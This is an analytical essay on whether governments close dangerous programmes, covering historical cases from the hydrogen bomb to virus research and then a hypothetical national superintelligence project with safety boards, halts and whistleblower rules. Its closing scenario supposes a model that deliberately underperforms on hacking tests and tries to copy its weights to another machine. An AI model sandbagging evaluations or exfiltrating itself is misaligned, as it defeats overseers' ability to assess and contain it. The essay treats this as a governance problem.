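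Six of them wrote that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever build it. They also feared that radioactivity from a few very large explosions might have global effects. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the bomb more strongly and proposed inviting other countries to renounce it together. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test from a distance, so it would not have to rely on Soviet promises. Both groups said that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with the atomic bombs it already had.

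Three of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission agreed with their advisers, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, influential members of Congress and other leading physicists, such as Edward Teller, wanted to go ahead. President Truman asked three officials for a recommendation and met them for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When the officials said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

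The United States tested a full-scale thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952. It yielded 10.4 megatons, roughly 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955.

Truman's critics say that he could have waited. Herbert York, who later ran the laboratory that Teller helped to found, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the Americans could have caught up even if the Soviet Union had gone first. But Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness, and would have gone ahead either way. Both may be right. Waiting might have done the United States little harm, but it probably would not have prevented the bomb.

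The advisers' opposition also weakened when the work went well. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would clearly work, and several members of the committee stopped objecting. Oppenheimer explained in 1954 that when people see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. The scientists a government relies on for warnings may be most cautious while a project looks difficult.

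### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Some of the same physicists had already considered a much larger danger. In the summer of 1942 Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to set off more, the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the research. Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that they agreed "these bombs must never be made" unless the calculations gave a firm and reliable answer that the air and the sea could not explode.

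Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at the Los Alamos laboratory, soon concluded that ignition was impossible. The best-known written version of the calculation is a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. It compares two quantities at each temperature:

*safety factor = energy the hot air loses as radiation ÷ energy its nuclear reactions release*

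A fire can spread only if the factor falls below 1. The physicists deliberately assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted far more easily than seemed likely. Even so, the factor never fell below about 1.6, a value it reached only at around 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of an atomic bomb. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they called for further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The report is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first test.

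A safety factor of 1.6 describes how far from danger the air would be if the assumptions were right. Physicists cannot convert it into a probability of disaster, because that depends on how likely the assumptions are to be wrong. This is a reason to doubt a famous story about the project. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton said he and his colleagues had decided to stop if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this in 1976 and insisted that the physics had ruled out ignition altogether. Nobody has produced a wartime document that contains the limit, and the report contains no such odds. Compton may have simplified the story, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

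If Compton's memoir is accurate, the episode is some of the best evidence for the second claim. He and Oppenheimer feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and Compton still wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. But they never had to act on this view, because the calculations did not show a serious risk. They were also scientists running a project, and it is uncertain what President Roosevelt would have done if the calculations had shown one.

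Germany's leaders heard about a similar danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that scientists could control a nuclear chain reaction with certainty. Hitler disliked the idea that the earth might turn into a glowing star. Speer gave up the plan to build a bomb in 1942, but his reason was that the physicists told him it would take years, too long to affect the war.

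Nuclear physicists made a serious error in a later calculation. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, expecting a yield of about 6 megatons. The yield was 15, because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The mistake shows that a government's best experts can be wrong by a factor of two and a half about something they built themselves. It does not show that the earlier calculation was unreliable, since that one had a large margin for error and this one had little.

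### Particle colliders and the courts

In 1999 newspapers reported that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, might destroy the world. It would smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Critics worried that the collisions might create black holes, make empty space collapse into a different state, or produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of themselves.

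The laboratory's director asked four physicists to examine the fears, including Wit Busza, who led an experiment at the new collider. They found theoretical reasons to rule out all three disasters. They also pointed out that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

Another group of physicists used similar evidence to calculate that the chance of a disaster was below two in 100 million. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent objected that this sounded more reassuring than it was. With six billion people alive, that limit allowed for 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious limit from Busza's group allowed for 60,000. No safety inspector would approve an experiment expected to kill 120 people. These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could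 be zero, as Busza and his colleagues believed on theoretical grounds. But Kent's objection applies to anyone who relies on the limits alone.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, prompted the same fears on a larger scale. CERN, the intergovernmental organisation that built it, published a safety review in 2008 by five physicists, most of them on its own staff. They also relied on cosmic rays, but critics had pointed out that a tiny black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might be slow enough to remain inside it. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied that white dwarfs and neutron stars are so dense that they would trap even a fast black hole, yet many have survived for billions of years.

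Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg accepted that the LHC was very probably safe, but asked how much confidence any such argument could justify. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010) they split the risk into two parts:

*P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)*

Suppose an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the risk would be one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the total risk is about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. The numbers are invented, but this example shows why several independent arguments are more useful than one very precise calculation, and why it helps to have reviewers with no stake in the project.

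In September 2008 a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed a suit by Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho against the Large Hadron Collider, partly because the American contribution of about $531 million was too small a share of the project for US environmental law to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 and treated the alleged harm as speculative. The European Court of Human Rights had already refused to order a halt to the project. Germany's Constitutional Court told another complainant that the size of a possible disaster did not excuse her from explaining how it could happen.

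None of these courts decided whether the physics was right. To do so, the judges would have had to choose between thousands of physicists and a few critics. The critics' case was weak, and both colliders have since run for years without harm. But a court that followed the same rules would also dismiss a sound warning about a public project if the person who brought it had no legal standing or could not yet fully explain the danger.

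### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two research groups, both with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, announced that they had changed H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Supporters said the work would help governments recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines to prevent a pandemic, but critics feared that an accident could start one.

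Scientists disagreed about the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who wanted a moratorium, estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu experiments, calculated that an accident in his own laboratory would lead to onward infections less than once in 33 billion years. Even allowing for the different events considered, the estimates are more than a millionfold apart. Fouchier reasonably took account of his laboratory's particular precautions, but he left little room for them to fail in unexpected ways, and he was assessing his own work.

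Accidents in 2014 temporarily settled the argument over whether to fund research expected to make viruses more dangerous. Staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government building near Washington. In October the White House stopped new funding for such research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked scientists who already had funding to pause their work. Officials later exempted some projects.

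The pause ended after three years, in December 2017, when the government resumed funding and created a committee to review risky proposals first. The committee examined only three projects in its first three years, so most research on dangerous viruses never reached it. Supporters could reply that few projects met the definition for review. Critics thought the agencies funding the work also decided which projects to send to the committee, and had little reason to send many.

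After COVID-19, the possibility of a laboratory leak became a political issue. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for such research in China and other countries of concern, and suspended funding at home until officials wrote a new policy. The National Institutes of Health identified dozens of projects to suspend, including work on tuberculosis that many scientists did not consider especially dangerous. The order gave officials 120 days to write the policy, but they took more than 14 months. The resulting July 2026 policy, which also covers mirror organisms, does not bind laboratories that take no federal money.

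The American government has therefore restricted this work twice, partly because of a danger to people everywhere. But it gave up relatively little, because the research offered no weapon and no large profit, and a government could believe that other methods would produce vaccines. A pandemic from a modified flu virus would also be far more likely to kill millions of people than everyone.

### What the closures have in common

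| Programme | Who judged the danger | Worth to the state | What decided the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | Several departments and outside scientists | Low, given nuclear weapons | Little military use, and a wish to discourage copies |
| South African bombs | Foreign ministry, then a committee of experts | Lost once the Cubans left | New security, new president, probably fear of a successor |
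| Soviet biological weapons | Mostly the people who ran them | Doubtful, but valued by the military | Secrecy and the power of insiders |
| Hydrogen bomb | Official advisers | Very high | Expectation that the Soviet Union would build one |
| First atomic bomb | Project physicists | Very high | Calculation that ignition would not happen |
| Colliders | Physicists, many linked to the projects | Scientific knowledge and prestige | Arguments from theory and cosmic rays |
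| Risky virus research | Rival groups of scientists, then officials | Modest | Accidents, then COVID-19 and politics |

The two governments that closed a whole weapons programme either no longer needed the weapon or had something better. Danger to everyone was rarely the deciding reason. Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb despite his advisers' warning about global fallout, because he thought the Soviet Union would have one anyway.

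Nixon's decision is the strongest counterexample. He gave global epidemics as a reason, and he acted alone, two years before the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty, although his generals wanted to keep weapons that had only just become ready. His concern about epidemics therefore seems to have been more than decoration. However, germs threatened humanity and made poor weapons partly for the same reason, which was that nobody could control where they spread.

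Nixon's other choices suggest that danger alone would not have been enough. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons that do not reproduce and cannot cause an epidemic. He also kept thousands of nuclear warheads, which threatened humanity at least as much as the germs did, and cited them as the reason he no longer needed the germs. That would have been hard to do if he had given up the germs mainly because they could kill everyone. Most plausibly, their low value had already made them easy to give up, and the danger strengthened the case.

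The 2014 pause in funding for the virus research is a clearer example of a government acting because of danger, since the work had not suddenly become less useful. Officials stopped the funding within months of the laboratory accidents, but they made exceptions and resumed it three years later. The case supports the idea that a government will give up something of modest value for safety, at least for a while.

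Soviet leaders had the same nuclear substitute as Nixon and a treaty that obliged them to stop, but they expanded their programme. Having a substitute is not enough to make a government close a programme. In Washington and Pretoria, people outside the programme had been able to question it, whereas in Moscow the scientists and officers who depended on the programme also controlled what the leaders knew about it, and could move a laboratory to Kazakhstan after an order to close it. Outside advice is not enough either, since Truman received plenty of it and still went ahead with the hydrogen bomb.

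Seven cases are too few to establish a rule. Four of them are weapons programmes that a government either clearly closed or deliberately expanded: the two biological programmes, the South African bombs and the hydrogen bomb. If someone who knew nothing about these four labelled two of them "no longer valuable" at random, the labels would match the two closures one time in six. A historian who already knows which programmes were closed can match them much more often, but that is not evidence for the rule. The match also depends on how Soviet germ weapons are labelled, and it disappears if they count as having lost their value.

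The selection of cases is also biased. These cases are famous because they ended in a dramatic decision, an accident or a lawsuit. Governments have probably dropped other dangerous ideas before anyone had spent much money on them. They may also have continued secret programmes that no defector has described. South Africa disclosed its bombs only after it had destroyed them and most of the documents.

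None of these governments had concluded that its own programme was likely to kill everyone. Compton and Oppenheimer came closest to facing that possibility, and they responded as the second claim predicts, though the project did not yet have a bomb to give up and the calculation was not complete.

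## Whether a government would close its own AI project

As of December 2026, the United States does not appear to have a central government project to build superintelligence. Private companies do the frontier work, and the government is one of their customers. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October, Ackerman (2026) was still urging the government to take them over.

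The closest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. It brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the Department of Energy's laboratories, according to the US government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects. AI developers have pledged a further $2.4 billion of computing power, according to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

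If the government closed the Genesis Mission, scientists would lose a research tool, but the companies would go on building models. The Pentagon could also drop all its AI suppliers, as it has dropped Anthropic, without ending any company's frontier work. The second claim therefore does not yet apply to any publicly known American superintelligence project.

The United States or China could run a secret government AI project. China's government wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. Katzke and Futerman think such a project's data centres would reveal it, but other states might see the buildings without learning whether a company or a government ran them.

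### Why MIRI expects a national project

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says the US government will likely race to build superintelligence itself or take close control of the companies that do. It predicts that officials will step in as AI starts to affect military and economic power, and notes that some important decision-makers already take the idea seriously. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. At their peak, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of American GDP a year. The same share today would be roughly $150 billion a year, or 30 times what agencies had committed to the Genesis Mission by July.

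MIRI's forecast has no firm date. Nineteen months after it appeared, the administration was still relying on a voluntary accord with the companies.

MIRI's researchers think a national project would be extremely dangerous, mainly because it would hurry. It would probably use AI systems to design better AI systems, and nobody yet knows how to give such systems the right goals or detect one that is pretending to have them. The researchers list seven ways for the project to fail:

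1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Dangerous abilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
3. The race leads to war.
4. Progress stalls for lack of computing power or better methods.
5. People lose control of the AI.
6. The AI does not give the United States a decisive advantage over its rivals.
7. Somebody uses the AI to seize power, or political obstacles prevent its use.

The fourth would be mostly a waste of money, but several of the others could be catastrophic. The project has to avoid all seven to succeed, so even with a 90% chance of avoiding each one, it would be more likely to fail than succeed. The researchers give no probabilities. They campaign for a worldwide halt, so they have a reason to stress the dangers. But most items on the list should worry even someone who expects AI to be easy to control.

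### Why a government might stop

Katzke and Futerman start from the usual argument for racing, that superintelligence would let its owner overpower any other country's armed forces. If that is true, a government that lost control of its system would face something stronger than its own army. The same assumption implies that losing control is more likely, because a decisive lead requires very fast progress. Slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or attack. With such fast progress, control methods that worked on one system might soon fail on a far stronger one. They do not estimate how likely this is. If a government doubted that superintelligence would be so powerful, it would have less reason to fear it, but also less reason to race.

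A single project would also be easier to halt than several companies. MIRI opposes a national project, but its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accepts this point and suggests that the staff could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a worldwide halt. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, adds that a single project could keep one set of danger thresholds without pressure from a careless domestic competitor. Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead.

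A head of government might also close the project out of self-interest. The few people in charge of a superintelligence could use it to overthrow the government that had paid for it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to be ready to respond to an internal coup, if necessary with an emergency shutdown or military intervention. A president who distrusted the project's managers might shut it down, but he could instead replace them with people loyal to him.

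### Why it might not

A government can justify almost any risk by pointing to a rival. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens by saying that the country is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win it. In December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape human control and says nobody can put a brake on its development.

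Katzke and Futerman give an example in which even a government that took the danger seriously would go ahead. Suppose the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States stops. China might then lose control of its system or use it to dominate the United States, and the American government considers all three outcomes equally bad. It therefore compares a 10% risk with a 20% risk and carries on.

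The answer changes if we count only human extinction. If China's system were also 10% likely to escape and kill everyone, stopping would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 2%. A government that cares about its own survival can therefore have good reason to continue a project that humanity would want it to close.

Katzke and Futerman still think states can avoid the race, because each would prefer that neither side built superintelligence. In their illustrative scores, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do so. The threshold is this low only because Katzke and Futerman assume that even a state that builds alone does badly. A government that was 90% sure of controlling its system would score building alone much higher.

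The government might also be poorly informed about the danger and the rival. The project's staff and sponsors would assess their own work in secret, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that such an organisation will naturally favour staff who think the risk is small. Staff would also have a reason to exaggerate foreign progress. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, American technology shares fell sharply, although later analysis suggested that existing trends had made its performance predictable.

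Finally, a head of government who closed the project would give up an enormous source of personal power. A president who expected the project to become the de facto world government that Forethought describes would be a poor judge of whether to close it.

### Checks inside the project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to make a central project safer, based partly on interviews with experts, but takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea.

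Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the computing power used for a model grew by a set multiple, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings would go to the president and the project's safety teams at the same time. American officials already have a similar system, CRITIC, for threats to national security. In its first year, it cut the average time for a critical report to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

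Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a colleague who had no contact with the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. A pause of more than about an hour would need a senior official's approval. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same colleague, because the computers would have no outside connection. The main drawback is that a spy on the staff could stop the work by claiming to be worried.

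A civilian board of technical experts would have to give its approval before the main training, after it, before staff used the model in their work, and before the model gained access to more systems or data. Each time, the developers would have to show that the next stage was safe. The board would need a supermajority to approve that stage, or to restart training after a pause. It would also limit how much authority AI researchers could have and how far they could speed up the work.

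The table asks what would happen if the president wanted to continue anyway.

| Check | Who could enforce it against the president |
|---|---|
| Urgent warnings | Nobody, because the president can read a warning and ignore it |
| Halt by a staff member | Staff who refuse to restart the work |
| Board vote, including limits on AI researchers | Courts or Congress, if the board's powers are in law |
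| Inspector general who audits safety | Congress, if the inspector reports to it |
| Separate team that estimates the risk | Nobody, though its figures could help the board or Congress |
| Separate team that tracks foreign rivals | Nobody, for the same reason |

The design makes it much easier to stop the work than to continue it. A president or a junior engineer could halt it alone, while restarting it would take most of the board. Appointments would follow the model of an existing nuclear safety board, which has up to five members, with no more than three from one party. If a five-member AI board needed a two-thirds vote to restart the project, two members could keep it closed by voting no.

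But Congress would have to create the board by law, which normally requires the president's signature. The president would also nominate its members and could choose people who shared his views. Inspectors general have even less job security. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

Staff who refuse to work may be the strongest internal check on a government project, since a president cannot train a model himself. This check weakens as AI systems take over the research and the project needs fewer people. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence should have principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Nobody can yet guarantee that a system would apply such principles as intended.

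Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers will be able to prove very advanced models safe by the time they can build them. A government that followed her rules would therefore have to pause development, perhaps for a long time, so one determined to win a race probably wouldn't adopt them.

### Checks from outside

Congress could refuse to fund the project, and a president cannot veto that refusal. Some members want to go further. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. In response, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Most voters may agree with her. Townhall cites a September poll in which a majority, including most Trump voters, favoured an immediate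 halt to superintelligence development.

A national project could weaken both kinds of pressure. Voters cannot object to a failed test they never hear about, and only a few members of Congress might have access to the details. Companies could also supply computing power without waiting for Congress to pay, as they have promised to do for the Genesis Mission.

Courts would find it even harder to intervene. Judges dismissed lawsuits against particle colliders whose designs and safety reviews were public, and few people would know enough about a secret AI project to sue.

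Whistleblowers could give legislators and courts the facts they lacked, but existing American law might not protect them. Government contractors can report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, and creating a way to settle technical disputes internally. At the US nuclear regulator, a three-person panel reviews an employee's objection, and some agencies let a representative speak for an employee who wants to stay anonymous.

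Allies have some influence because no country makes advanced chips entirely by itself. Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for chip factories. In Forethought's account, however, their aim would be to get a copy of the model weights. Sharing the weights would spread the danger if nobody could control the system. Forethought prefers a project that several democracies run together, so that each could oppose a partner that became authoritarian. The partners might also disagree about safety, which could help whichever government wanted to stop.

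Foreign inspectors could reassure a government that its rival had stopped too. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty limited to superintelligence could meet this condition, since building it would require enormous data centres that governments could keep separate from ordinary military computing. They concede that this would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use less computing power.

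Hastings-Woodhouse is more cautious about inspections, because a forbidden training run leaves no physical trace comparable to enriched uranium. She wants a national laboratory to develop chips that could report or block forbidden computations. According to one proposal, a convincing prototype is about 18 months away. In the meantime, a rival might sabotage the project, but the rival would be trying to protect itself and might continue its own project.

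### A warning with a rival six months behind

Suppose the US government runs a central project with Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards, and its intelligence agencies believe China is six months behind. A new model has finished its main training. During a test, it deliberately does badly on hacking tasks it can solve, then tries to copy its weights to another machine.

1. **The engineer decides whether to stop.** She can halt all work on the model or treat the behaviour as a fault and repair it. This could go either way, because similar faults may have turned out to be harmless. A quick repair might also teach the model to hide what it is doing.
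2. **The warning goes up.** The risk team and the board receive it within hours. In a project without these rules, a manager who had promised results could keep the report to himself.
3. **The risk team estimates the danger.** No accepted method exists. The team settles on a 15% chance of losing control if work resumes immediately, but another group of experts could reasonably have said 2% or 50%.
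4. **The intelligence team checks the lead.** A solid six months would make a short pause cheap. If the lead might really be three months, even a short pause looks dangerous.
5. **The board votes.** Two of its five members think the model is unsafe, so the project stays closed for now.
6. **The president decides whether to accept this.** He can wait while researchers work on the problem, seek an agreement with China, or order the staff to ignore the board.

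The president's choice depends on a few uncertain numbers. Suppose a four-month pause would reduce the chance of losing control to 8%, and he thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control.

| Choice | Chance that China wins first | Total chance of a terrible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Continue now | 0% | 15% |
| Pause, with a secure lead | 5% | 12.6% |
| Pause, with a doubtful lead | 10% | 17.2% |
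| Stop for good, alone | 50% | 50% |
| Stop for good, with inspections on both sides | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, China wins during the pause 5% of the time, and the United States loses control in 8% of the remaining cases. The total is below 15%, so the president pauses. If China's chance of winning during the pause is 10%, the total rises above 15% and he continues. An intelligence error of five percentage points would therefore reverse the decision, and people inside the project may have an interest in making that error.

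Stopping alone looks terrible to this president. But if he cared only about extinction, and the Chinese system were also 15% likely to escape and kill everyone, stopping alone would halve the risk to 7.5%. Either way, his best choice is an agreement with inspections, but he would have to arrange it before his lead ran out. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends telling China about the pause, showing it evidence of the danger if possible, and opening talks on a treaty. iDNES.cz reports that Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed that AI needs safeguards, which gives the two countries some basis for talks. However, Chinese officials might see the evidence of danger mainly as proof of the American model's power.

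If the researchers have not solved the problem after four months, the president faces the same choice with a lead of only two months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that some safety problems could take years or decades to solve. A government that paused for four months and then resumed would have been more cautious than many people expect. But if the model was still deadly, the government would not have done what the second claim predicts.
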